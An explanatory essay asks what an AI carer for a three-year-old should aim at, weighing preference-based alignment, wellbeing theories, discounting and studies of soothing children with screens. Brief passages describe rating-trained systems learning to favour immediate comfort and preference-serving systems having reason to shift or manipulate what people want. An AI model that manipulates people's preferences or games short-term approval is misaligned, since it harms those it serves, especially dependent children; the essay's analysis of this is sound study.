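# What an AI Carer Should Aim At When the Being in Its Care Cannot Yet State Preferences

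## Why can a carer not simply follow the preferences of a young child?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Most of its methods use the preferences of the person served as a guide. This is a sensible starting point for an adult who wants a train timetable or a shorter email. An infant or young child is a harder case because she has few settled preferences and her carer helps form the ones she develops later.

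An AI carer is an AI system that makes or shapes everyday decisions for a being that depends on it, such as what a child eats, when she sleeps and how she spends an afternoon. Conversational toys and chatbots for children already do a small part of this. An AI carer's target is the outcome its developers build it to bring about. Developers can let an adult user decide much of that target, but somebody else has to decide it for a small child.

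In an invented example, an AI carer looks after Ana, who is three, and can choose between three routines. Under Soothing, Ana gets videos when she asks for them and comfort as soon as she frets. Under Play, she spends her days in free play with other children, including the falls and quarrels. Under Training, she practises the violin for long hours every day. A carer that simply followed her preferences would ask her, or watch what she reached for, and on many mornings it would probably give her the videos. Few adults would think her choice settled what was good for her.

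### Four things a carer might aim at

Wellbeing is what is good for a being in itself, as opposed to what is useful to it or good for others. A vaccination is useful to Ana, while freedom from pain is more plausibly good for her in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts wellbeing with the goodness of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good, but not good *for* the painting. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists of, and their theories suggest different aims for a carer.

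A carer could aim at the child's happiness. Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. A father who blows on his daughter's grazed knee and pulls faces until she laughs is doing what a hedonist would recommend. In *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, Skelton (2015) grants that hedonism fits much of what people ordinarily believe about small children, but he ultimately rejects it.

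A carer could also aim at what the child will later prefer. Desire theory holds that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, or would want if better informed. It became popular largely because economists found pleasure hard to measure and turned to choices, which anyone can observe. A young child wants few of the things that matter to her, so a carer who follows this theory has to consider what she will want later. Parents do this when they brush the teeth of a three-year-old who objects, because she will want healthy teeth as an adult.

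Objective list theory is the view that some things, such as friendship or play, are good for a being whether or not it wants them. Skelton imagines a child who could spend the afternoon with her friends or watching television, and would be equally happy either way, both that afternoon and in the long run. Most people still think that seeing her friends is better for her, and a parent who switches off the television for that reason is aiming at an objective good. Skelton defends a hybrid theory, on which wellbeing consists in enjoying things that are worth enjoying. For young children, these include intellectual activity, loving and valuable relationships, and play. Neither the enjoyment nor the worth of the activity is enough alone, so an afternoon with friends would do nothing for the wellbeing of a child who was miserable throughout.

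The remaining candidate is capability, a real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well fed or reading. An aunt who teaches her niece to swim gives her a capability, even if the girl chooses never to swim again. This aim specifies what a person is able to do and leaves her to decide how to use that ability.

### How developers align a system to preferences

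The simplest way for an AI system to follow preferences is to carry out the request a user types. Chatbot developers also rely heavily on ratings, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers fit a model to many such judgements to predict which answer people would choose, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. The model serves as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that this procedure treats what people prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They give the example of students, many of whom are still developing the ability to judge when to rely on an AI system. Relying on it may wear that ability down.

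A system can also infer preferences from behaviour. The usual model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, treats people as roughly rational choosers:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The chance that a person makes choice c rises with the expected utility U of that choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option nearly every time. The system uses the formula in reverse to infer utilities from choices. If Ana takes the blocks rather than the drum three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in utility must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Her choices determine only that product, not β or the difference in utility separately. The method therefore cannot distinguish a strong liking in an erratic chooser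 from a mild liking in a careful one, which is a problem when it is meant for toddlers.

Following preferences is only one of several things that "alignment" could mean. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets and finds a difficulty with each. The last column of the table below applies each target to Ana.

| Target | What the system does | Difficulty that Gabriel raises | In Ana's case |
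|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for | She says "more", and the videos go on past bedtime |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be irrational or misinformed | She intends the next video and intends nothing about next year |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | People choose harmful things, and their wants shrink to fit what they have known | Her choices reflect what the carer has put in front of her |
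| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Reason and information are compatible with self-harming or unethical ends | A fully informed Ana would no longer be three |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is objectively best for her | It leaves open how to weigh other people's claims | The carer needs a theory of what is good for a small child |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them | Adults have to supply all the principles |

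The first four rows all depend on the will of the person served, and they are the ones that fail when that person is three years old. Gabriel himself prefers the last row, with principles that people who disagree about morality could accept as fair. He is also fairly optimistic about wellbeing, since he thinks most people agree on its core elements. But his examples include autonomy and a sense of self-worth, and he evidently had adults in mind.

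Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic. A preference, as economists and engineers use the term, is a ranking of two options that leaves out the reasons for it. People construct these rankings from their reasons and values. A woman might prefer one job to another because it is honest work, or because it is close to her mother. A system that learns the ranking but not the reasons will guess badly when new options turn up. Preferences also change. Sometimes they change because the person has learned something, and then a system could aim at what the person would want with better information. In other cases people come to value different things, and their later values are no better informed than their earlier ones. In those cases, a system that serves the person's current preferences has a reason to shift or manipulate them, while averaging over the person's past, present and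 future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align a system with the norms of its social role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant helps people make informed choices and stays agnostic about which option is best when a choice is hard. This proposal only partly applies to Ana. The relevant role is that of a good carer, who cannot stay agnostic about whether a three-year-old eats or sleeps. Anyone who writes down that role's norms has to say what carers are for, which leads back to the four aims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept that learning from preferences is reasonable in narrow settings where little is at stake, and choosing between two picture books is surely one of those.

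These criticisms have not displaced the practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical paradigm, and criticizes its methods for treating preferences as static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the point that matters most for a carer, which is that interaction with an AI system helps to form preferences. Testing whether the system satisfies preferences therefore cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. Six months of Soothing would plausibly leave Ana asking for videos, and six months of Play would leave her asking for her friends. Either routine could then pass the test by satisfying wants it had produced.

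### What a three-year-old has and lacks

Small children do have preferences, but they develop wants, stable preferences and the ability to state them at different times.

Children have preferences from an early age. *The Child as Econometrician* describes an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which children of 14 and 18 months tended to like goldfish crackers and dislike raw broccoli. Some early preferences last. The review *What do measures of gender identity tell us about gender identity* cites one study in which infants' preferences for gender-typical toys stayed constant from 3 to 18 months, and another in which preferences at 6 months predicted those at age 4.

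Evidence that infants' preferences are stable is patchy, and stability is hard to detect. *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others* reports an experiment in which 20 infants chose repeatedly between a puppet that had helped another and one that had hindered it. Thirteen chose the helper at first, but only five of those chose it again on the second trial. Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, ran a related test with 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months and swapped the puppets' positions between choices. Most of the infants kept choosing from the same side. A carer that never swapped the toys' positions would mistake this habit for a preference for one of the toys. However, the puppets differed only in the colour of their shirts, and infants seem less prone to this habit when one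 of the objects stands out. The experiments show that infants' choices can easily mislead an observer, but they are weaker evidence that the infants had no preference.

By preschool age, children's preferences are more consistent. Brocas and Carrillo (2020), in *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?*, explain that an observer can rank what a child likes only if her choices are consistent. If she picks apple over banana and banana over cherry, but cherry over apple, the three fruits can't be ranked. Garon, Doucet and Inness (2024), in *Decomposing decision-making in preschoolers*, gave children with an average age of just over four every possible pairing of six toys, 15 choices in all, and counted inconsistencies of this kind. The average error score was 0.20, and scores were almost unrelated to age within the group. Children differed in how well they could hold a preference steady, which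 Garon and colleagues treat as one of the abilities behind good decisions. So Ana may well have a rough ranking of her toys, but that is far from having a view about how to spend her childhood.

Stating preferences is a further skill. *Validation of an iPad activity* found a picture questionnaire on food and exercise unsuitable for children under four. Among children old enough to use it, stated food preferences matched actual choices well, but stated preferences between activities matched poorly and depended on the situation. Soothing, Play and Training differ mainly in their activities, so what Ana says she prefers would be least dependable for the choice the carer has to make.

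Young children also tend to misjudge what they will want in the future. In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children’s Reasoning about Future Preferences*, Lee and Atance (2016) showed three- and four-year-olds pairs of items such as Kool-Aid and coffee, or picture books and newspapers, and asked which they would like best when they were grown up. A child who always chose the adult item would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Children answering for themselves averaged 0.18, mostly because they assumed their adult selves would like what they like now. Children asked about another child's future averaged about 0.63, which suggests that they can partly reason about future preferences but that a strong present want gets in the way. The group answering for themselves had only 16 children, but the result fits an older finding that Lee and Atance cite, in which children made thirsty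 by pretzels tended to predict that they would also want water the next day.

Planning shows a similar pattern. *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight* reports that four- and five-year-olds can usually describe what they will do tomorrow accurately, as judged by their parents, while three-year-olds tend not to. Laboratory tests may understate what children do at home. In Ayson and Atance (2024), *Children’s mental time travel into the future*, the mothers of 12 children, some of them three or four years old, reported on their children's remarks for a week, and the themes included future wishes and intentions. "I want to go to the beach tomorrow" is a real wish about the future, but it doesn't help a carer decide about the violin.

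Skelton argues against applying desire theory to young children for three reasons. First, a child's actual desires are too few to cover what matters to her. She may, for instance, have no desire to be in touch with reality rather than with a pleasant illusion. Second, considering what she would want if she were better informed does not help, because she would already need reasonably developed values. Third, desire theory appeals largely because it respects a person's authority over her own good, which a three-year-old does not yet have. This last step is the most open to dispute, because one could hold that Ana has some authority, over which jumper she wears or whom she hugs, but not enough to choose a routine.

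### Toddlers, ten-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds

This does not hold for all children. Skelton says that the average 16-year-old has very little in common with the average 2-year-old, and he proposes separate theories of wellbeing for younger and older children. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that one theory covers every being whose life can go well or badly. On their view, if hedonism is true of Ana, it is also true of her mother.

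The practical difference between ages is less controversial. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, had children aged 5 to 11 choose between toys, between ways of sharing and between lotteries. They link consistent choice to children's knowledge of their own preferences, which develops gradually over those years. A ten-year-old who says she hates the violin is therefore giving her carer serious evidence, though she may know little about what she will care for at thirty. A sixteen-year-old can usually give reasons, make plans and understand much of what she would be giving up, so her carer needs to justify overriding her preference rather than following it.

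### What is good for Ana, who may decide, and what a machine can pursue

If Play is the best routine for Ana, that alone does not entitle the AI carer to impose it on parents who have chosen Training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with how others live. Likewise, if the parents have the right to choose, their choice of Training does not make it good for Ana.

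Adults who use AI systems can often avoid this difficulty by deciding for themselves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, and it answers the charge of paternalism by letting users and communities set the goals. On this view, the user's authorisation separates guidance from imposition. Ana cannot give that authorisation. Researchers already work around the same problem by asking parents for consent, as in Lee and Atance's study, where the children agreed aloud to take part and their parents gave written informed consent. Ana's family could likewise set goals on her behalf, but those would be the family's goals, and someone would still need to show that they served her.

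What an AI carer should aim at is a different question from what developers can build it to pursue. Gabriel doubts that developers can first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values they like. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as happiness, better than it suits rights and fixed limits. A camera can count Ana's smiles, but nobody has an obvious way to score her friendships or the opportunities she will have at twenty. This is a reason to expect developers to drift towards happiness as the target, whether or not it is the right one.

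## Is it enough to keep the child happy?

Happiness is easy to count, but there are other reasons to aim at it. Most of what adults do for a baby looks like an attempt to make her feel better. They feed her, warm her, pick her up when she cries and play peekaboo because it makes her laugh. Skelton adds the example of a child's excitement as she waits for the Easter Bunny, which seems good for her whether or not it leads to anything else.

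The philosopher Richard Brandt went further and held that happiness is all that adults want for young children. For adults, he accepted a version of desire theory, on which a person's good depends on what she would want after confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. He thought children were obviously different, writing that "we want to make them happy and avoid distress". He seems to have considered the matter settled, and Skelton finds it unclear how the remark fits with the rest of Brandt's theory. But many parents would say much the same about what they want for a new baby.

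A child also needs very few abilities for hedonism to apply to her. A newborn can be in pain without the concept of pain, an opinion about her life or any idea of tomorrow. Exactly which abilities she needs depends on what pleasure is, and Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two answers among the early utilitarians. For Jeremy Bentham, pleasures were feelings that share a pleasant quality, which people recognise but cannot define. James Mill also suggested that people identify sensations as pleasant if they would like to prolong them, and as painful if they would end them at once if they could. An infant seems capable of having such feelings and of reacting in these ways. The choice between the accounts matters for an AI carer. On Mill's account, Ana's cry of "more" when the video stops comes close to showing that she was enjoying it, whereas on Bentham's she might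 ask for more out of habit while feeling very little.

Sumner came to think that happiness covers more than pleasure. A child can be happy lying on the grass without enjoying anything in particular, or unhappy moping all afternoon without being in pain. In later work he defined happiness as finding one's life satisfying or rewarding, and he equated young children's wellbeing with this kind of happiness. Skelton considers this an improvement on hedonism, partly because it gives some weight to the child's own view of how she is doing. Adults ask children how a plan would make them feel, and they take the answer seriously.

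But "rewarding" and "fulfilling" are sophisticated ideas. A three-year-old who has had a lovely day at the beach probably can't judge that the day was fulfilling, let alone her life. Skelton suggests that Sumner could require only some judgement by the child about how things feel to her, which she might show by saying "I like it here" or perhaps by refusing to leave. Even this may be too much for an infant, whose wellbeing might consist at least partly in feelings that involve no judgement. Weakening the definition is reasonable, but the more Sumner weakens it to include infants, the closer it gets to the hedonism he wanted to replace.

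### The experience machine

On both theories, a child's wellbeing depends entirely on how her life feels to her. The best-known objection to such views is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In this thought experiment, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has whatever experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while believing they are real. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in.

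Skelton asks whether it would be best for a child to be plugged into an experience machine. The machine would give her all the satisfaction of close friendships, a safe and stimulating home and loving parents. She would never discover that none of it was real, and on balance she would be happier than outside it. If wellbeing is happiness, plugging her in would be best for her.

Most people recoil, but that alone proves little, because parents have a duty to bring up their own children. Handing a daughter over to a machine and its scientists could breach that duty even if she were better off inside. Skelton's argument therefore relies on how parents would feel about the choice. They have strong reason to want their child's life to go well. If happiness were all that made her life go well, they should feel torn between their duty to raise her and their wish to benefit her. Except in rare cases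 they would feel no such conflict, and he infers that they already believe she would be missing something good for her, such as real relationships and real play.

The example is cleaner with a child. An adult might be worse off in the tank simply because she wants contact with reality and isn't getting it, which a desire theorist can accept. A toddler may have no such want, in which case frustrated desire can't be what makes the machine bad for her. But parents who imagine the tank are likely to imagine power cuts and careless scientists too, whatever the philosopher has told them to assume. Their lack of inner conflict might show only that they don't believe the machine would work.

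The objection also doesn't apply to relieving unhappiness, which is half of a carer's job. Skelton notes that unhappiness based on an illusion seems to be just as bad for a person as any other kind. A girl who is terrified of a monster under the bed is badly off even though there is no monster, and her carer has good reason to comfort her.

### What hedonists reply

Hedonists can try to explain the intuition without giving up their theory. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009), a post on its ethics blog, points out that people tend to enjoy most of the things that critics of hedonism propose as further goods. It asks whether anyone would want a life of achievement without any enjoyment. People who chase enjoyment directly also tend to get less of it. Parents who value their daughter's friendships as good in themselves may therefore raise a happier daughter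 than parents who aim directly at her happiness. If so, people would learn to treat friendship as good in itself even if only happiness mattered.

Skelton answers this by comparing two equally happy afternoons, one that a child spends with friends and one in front of the television. He also rules out any difference in the long run, so a hedonist ought to be indifferent between them. Parents prefer the afternoon with friends, and the usual effects of friendship on happiness cannot explain why.

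A hedonist could say that the enjoyment is of a better kind. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post notes that some hedonists rank helping others or listening to late Beethoven above an evening of beer and action movies. But the hedonist has to say what makes an afternoon with friends the higher pleasure. If the answer is that the friends are real and the child is doing something with them, more matters than how the afternoon feels. Perhaps a better reply is that people can't imagine the long-run effects being equal. Parents have spent years learning that children who play with friends do well, and they may still prefer the friends when told to ignore the consequences. Skelton says, correctly, that parents reach their verdict without first calculating happiness, but a habit would produce the verdict just as fast.

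Other hedonists attack the intuitions directly with a debunking argument, which explains a belief by causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Sharon Hewitt, whose work Skelton discusses, argues that personal and cultural habits and a liking for the familiar shape what people want and what strikes them as good. Parents who grew up prizing friendship will feel that a friendless life in a tank is a poor one, whether or not that is true.

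Skelton replies that hedonists depend on the same kind of evidence. John Stuart Mill argued for the value of happiness from what people desire, and Henry Sidgwick argued for it from intuition. If neither counts as evidence, it is hard to see what could support hedonism, and the result is scepticism about whether anything is good for anyone. Hewitt answers that happiness is a special case because people experience its goodness directly when they feel it. Skelton doubts that this experience is any more reliable, since evolution could have made happiness seem good in itself merely because creatures that pursued it survived and had offspring. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post instead uses evolution to question the value of achievement. It suggests that people may prize achievement because doing so helped their ancestors to survive, but accepts that this does not refute its value.

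This reply shows that hedonists can't throw out only the intuitions they dislike, but it doesn't show that the remaining intuitions are reliable. Skelton himself says there is no trouble-free way around the experience machine. He arrives at his hybrid theory by rejecting the claim that wellbeing is happiness alone while keeping happiness as a necessary part of it. He observes that picture books for young children are consistently about happiness, together with things like friendship and play.

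He also concedes that a child who enjoys a sweet drink or laughs at a mindless joke is somewhat better off for it, though he calls this a low form of wellbeing. He accepts too that a child whose only alternatives were joyless or full of suffering would be better off in the machine. In *Children's Prudential Value*, Skelton describes a stricter hybrid theory, on which such happiness is at best useful to the child, and admits that this may be implausible. The concession seems more sensible, since it is hard to believe that a fit of giggles does nothing for a three-year-old. Hedonists and Skelton can therefore agree that misery counts heavily against a carer's routine, but they disagree about whether a happy child could still be missing out.

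### How far ahead the carer counts

Even a hedonist would not necessarily choose the videos, because hedonism counts the pleasures of a whole life. In an invented example, Ana's happiness from age three to 18 averages 9 out of 10 under Soothing, 7 under Play and 4 under Training. Over those 15 years, the totals are 135, 105 and 60 points, so a carer that stops counting at 18 would choose Soothing.

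Suppose that Play leaves Ana happier as an adult than Soothing would, by *d* points a year, because she has learned to make friends and to get over disappointments. Play has 30 points to make up, which would take 30/*d* years. If *d* is 2, it draws level when she is 33. If *d* is 1, she will be 48, and if *d* is 0.5, she will be 78. Training could eventually overtake Play, but it starts 45 points behind. If a musician's life were one point a year happier than the life Play leads to, Training would not catch up until she was 63. Richard Layard, an economist who studies happiness, was the principal author of a report for the Children's Society claiming that the aggressive pursuit of individual achievement harms British children. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post adds that, if hedonists are right, this pursuit may be harming the achievers too.

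Discounting has a similar effect to stopping early. Developers who train a system on rewards over time commonly make later rewards count for less. If each year's happiness counts for a fraction γ of the year before's, Soothing's lead during childhood is worth 2(1 − γ¹⁵)/(1 − γ). Play's later advantage is worth at most *d*γ¹⁵/(1 − γ), and that is if Ana lives for ever. Play can win only if

γ¹⁵ > 2/(2 + *d*)

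With *d* at 1, Soothing can be the worse routine only if γ is above about 0.973. A discount of 3 per cent a year (γ = 0.97) therefore makes Soothing the better routine however long she lives, though it looks harmless in code.

Training conversational systems on people's ratings of single answers doesn't account for effects nearly that far ahead, a short-sightedness that Denton and colleagues call "alignment myopia". This training especially favours comfort, because users feel relief and reassurance during the conversation and can reward them straight away. Their ratings can't reflect whether they will cope better with disappointment next month. If a video stops Ana crying in ten seconds and sitting with her through her fury takes a quarter of an hour, a carer trained on how content she looks in the next few minutes will learn to play the video, even if nobody intends that.

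Denton and colleagues worry that people who turn to an AI system for comfort will become dependent on it. A companion that is always available and rarely angry or disappointed may leave them less able to tolerate delay, disagreement and other people's needs. The evidence they review is mixed, and some of it suggests that companion chatbots reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate circle of friends. Most of the research concerns adults and adolescents, and Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on ratings is the sole cause of the harms. Their paper is more useful as an account of what such training rewards than as evidence of how it affects toddlers.

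Optimising over a longer period would not be enough. Denton and colleagues recall that developers of recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, first optimised for clicks and later for long-term measures such as whether users kept coming back. But people can come back every day to something that does them no good. An AI carer that maximised Ana's requests for videos over a year would be no better than one that maximised them over an hour.

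### Calming children with screens

Parents already face a version of the choice between Soothing and something slower. *Exploring the Beliefs of Latine Mothers and Fathers from Diverse Backgrounds* reports interviews with parents of children under five, in which 18 mothers and 18 fathers, or 90 per cent of those interviewed, said that mobile devices helped them manage their children in difficult moments. One mother said she could control her baby at home, but when he screamed in public, people looked at her and she handed him her phone. Caroline Fitzpatrick, a researcher at the Université de Sherbrooke, calls this method "very effective in the short term" in the ELTE university press release *Kids given ‘digital pacifiers’ to calm tantrums fail to learn*. But Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, argues in Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*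 that a device only distracts a child from her feelings and "doesn't teach a skill".

Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for tantrums?*, tested this with questionnaires that parents in 265 Canadian families filled in when their children were about three and a half and again a year later. At the start, 38 per cent said they regularly or frequently used media to calm an upset child. A year later, those parents rated their children about 0.30 points higher for anger on a seven-point scale than other parents did, and about 0.18 points lower for effortful control, the ability to hold back an automatic response and keep one's attention on a task. These figures allow for the child's earlier score, total screen time, parenting stress and family background. Each difference is about a quarter of the usual spread between children, which is noticeable but not large. The study found no such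 link for impulsivity.

Children's anger could also lead to more screen use, since parents of angrier children have more tantrums to stop. Konok and colleagues describe their results as bidirectional, but the evidence that angrier children later got more screens was weak (p = 0.094). The study also calls for caution because parents both rated their children and reported screen use, the latter through a single question. The first questionnaires went out during a Covid lockdown, and families that dropped out had tended to use screens for calming more often than those that stayed.

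A longer American study, *Evolving media use in early childhood* (Coyne, Maximiano Almeida and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It followed 467 children from the age of about 18 months. Children whose parents used media more to calm them at that age later showed more externalising behaviour, such as hitting others and being unable to sit still (β = 0.19, p = 0.045), but no more anxiety or other inward distress. Using media to keep a child busy had a slightly stronger link with the same behaviour (β = 0.23), which makes it less likely that calming is uniquely harmful. Coyne and colleagues did not control for parental stress, parenting style or household chaos, any of which could lead both to more screen use and to worse behaviour. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the children were about four and a half or six and a half at the final measurement.

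Other results are mixed. The review *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* describes a study by Radesky and colleagues in which calming children with devices and children's emotional reactivity predicted each other over time, specifically in boys and in children with more active, impulsive temperaments. It also cites a study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues that found no link between using screens to regulate children's emotions in lockdown and later behaviour problems. Snyder, Taylor and Cingel (2025) surveyed 449 parents and found that, after accounting for how parents responded to their children's feelings, using media to regulate children's emotions was associated with better emotion regulation in children aged four to seven. Because they surveyed parents only once, their result is weaker evidence about cause than the results of studies that followed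 children for years.

Frequent calming with screens probably does a little harm to some children's self-control, but the evidence is far from conclusive. None of these studies assigned families at random to use or avoid screens, and none measured how happy the children became, so we can't get a value for *d* from them. According to the BYU project behind Coyne's study, soothing with screens is not automatically harmful, but it may hold children back if it becomes the main way of dealing with their feelings. It isn't the main way in most families. In the Canadian sample, 62 per cent of parents used it rarely or never, and those who used it more presumably offered cuddles and explanations at other times. A carer following Soothing would use a screen every time Ana asked or fretted, which is far more often than most families in these studies did.

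## Could the carer aim at what the child will later want?

Parents who make a child do something she hates often tell her that she will thank them one day. They are appealing to the wants of a person who does not exist yet. A carer built to follow preferences might naturally do the same, because the adult Ana becomes will have plenty of preferences and be able to explain them. Doing so would also give the carer a reason to refuse a video that is keeping her quiet now.

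### Whose wants would count?

The carer could aim at what the child will actually prefer as an adult. On this view, if Ana is glad at thirty that someone made her practise the violin, then the practice was good for her. But adults can be badly informed about their own upbringing. A man may be glad of the rich food his grandmother gave him because he doesn't know it damaged his heart. Philosophers therefore tend to consider what the adult would prefer if better informed.

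Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. Skelton thinks this test is most attractive when someone is deciding what to do with their life, as in Brandt's example of a professor choosing where to work. The professor already has values, and the exercise helps him see which choice fits them.

Peter Railton proposed an ideal adviser instead. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her to want in her actual circumstances. Suppose a woman is visiting Lisbon and does not know the streets. A version of her who knew every street would not need a map, but would want the visitor to want one, so on Railton's account a map is good for the visitor.

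The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Under his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. This is difficult to apply to a child like Ana, because anyone who works out what she would want as an adult has to assume that she grew up under Soothing, Play or Training.

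### What would a fully informed three-year-old be?

Skelton doubts that a young child could go through cognitive psychotherapy, or that anyone could put her through it while treating her properly. It would be cruel to confront Ana vividly and repeatedly with the facts about illness, money and death. It would also reveal little, because her values are so undeveloped. Brandt himself later suggested that some people might not be mature enough for this kind of reflection.

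Skelton argues against Railton that informing a child to the required degree would turn her into an adult. He takes the child's own perspective as the standard for how well she is doing, and nobody can be vividly informed about a whole human life while keeping the perspective of a three-year-old. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Railton's adviser is supposed to differ from the person she advises, and an aunt can give a toddler good advice without sharing the toddler's perspective.

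Skelton's other, more damaging objection is that the adviser might arbitrarily discount the child's good, since Railton does not require her to care about the person she advises. The fully informed Ana is in effect an adult, and she may want the child to do whatever benefits adults. She could recommend that the child practise the violin for long hours because she herself would enjoy being able to play.

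A defender of Railton could stipulate that the adviser cares equally about every stage of Ana's life. This removes the bias, but an adviser who cares about three-year-old Ana has to know what is good for a three-year-old, and the theory was supposed to explain that. The defender might reply that the adviser could remember what she enjoyed and feared at that age. Then the child's own happiness would determine much of what is good for her, and the theory would have moved some way back towards hedonism.

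Skelton also questions whether adults have any authority over how well they fared as children. Sumner had suggested that people whose values change may reassess how well their lives were going earlier, but cannot revise how happy they were. Skelton replies that a child's wellbeing, like her happiness, may be fixed by the facts. A concert violinist who cried through her lessons at six can decide that they were worth it, but it is much less obvious that she can decide she was doing well at that age.

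### "You'll be glad I did it"

Some philosophers appeal to later approval for a more modest purpose: to judge whether parents may make a particular decision, without claiming that the child's approval makes it good for her. Gerald Dworkin described parental control as a wager that children will eventually see its wisdom, and called this future-oriented consent. Dana Howard (2015) explains its appeal in *Transforming Others*. Parents who disagree about whether home or school is better for a child can ask which she will endorse, and if they cannot imagine her future life, they can ask adults who have lived a similar one.

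The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows how this reasoning can mislead. Her main case concerns parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can give him a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, but doctors generally think these implants work best before the age of three, so the parents cannot wait for his opinion. If they refuse it, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf man, with friendships and interests shaped by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is, and neither they nor he will wish he had turned out completely different. The parents can therefore predict that they will be glad they refused the implant.

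But they would be just as glad if they had accepted it, because they would then love the hearing man. Harman thinks this does not fully explain the mistake, since someone could still conclude that the parents can't go wrong. She believes they can, because deafness limits a life in ways that she thinks its distinctive experiences do not outweigh. She traces the error to a principle that seems reasonable, which is that a person should prefer something now if she expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and will be no worse placed to judge by then.

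A similar principle may hold for beliefs, since beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth does not change in the meantime. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. Stevie's parents' love for him as he is makes their preference reasonable when he is twenty, but they do not yet have that reason when he is a baby. On Harman's view, people can value a deaf man exactly as he is without being committed to refusing implants for babies, which is an attractive result.

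Howard, like many members of the Deaf community, rejects Harman's claim that it is worse to be deaf, but she agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad. She thinks it fails because it considers only one of the options. Harman's example of good reasoning is deciding to work on a paper rather than go to a film because she will be glad of it the next day. Howard replies that this works only because Harman also assumes she would regret the film. If the alternative were an evening with an old friend, Harman would be glad either way, so expecting to be glad would not help her decide.

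Howard therefore proposes a test that compares possible futures. A prediction of later approval supports a decision if the child would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The comparison can also help when the child would be glad either way, if one of the two attitudes is less trustworthy. Her example, taken from the writer A. J. Liebling, is an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. He told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. His approval may be an adaptive preference, formed because the injury had left him few other lives to want. If his father had left his legs alone, he would have been glad of that too, and there would not be the same reason to doubt his attitude, so the comparison favours leaving them alone.

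Howard thinks the comparison does not settle Stevie's case, because Stevie could reasonably be glad of either decision. She concludes that his parents have to decide on other grounds, not that the options are equally good. The same is probably true of much of Ana's upbringing. Training is a harder case, because if long hours of practice from age three left her with no friends and no other skills, her later love of the violin would start to resemble the clown's love of his walk.

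### When the upbringing produces the approver

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient later endorses both her new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement did nothing to justify the treatment, apparently because the treatment had produced it. Howard thinks Rawls reaches this conclusion too quickly. Every value has some cause, and parents shape their children's values without consent all the time. A woman whose mother made her learn the piano may love music because of those lessons and still be able to explain what is good about it.

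Treating approval as evidence makes both points easier to see. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of people who had a good upbringing approve of it, and so do 90 per cent of people who had a bad one. Someone who thinks Ana's routine is equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that the adult Ana approves of it, should raise the chance that it was good from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. Her approval is very weak evidence because she would very likely have approved of a bad routine too.

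Disapproval would be more informative than approval. In this example, only 5 per cent of people with a good upbringing disapprove of it, compared with 10 per cent of those with a bad one, so a complaint would lower the chance that the upbringing was good to 5/(5 + 10), or 33 per cent. A carer should therefore take complaints from adults raised in a certain way more seriously than their thanks. Harman leaves open an exception, in which someone reasonably regrets a choice that was the best one, but she offers no convincing example.

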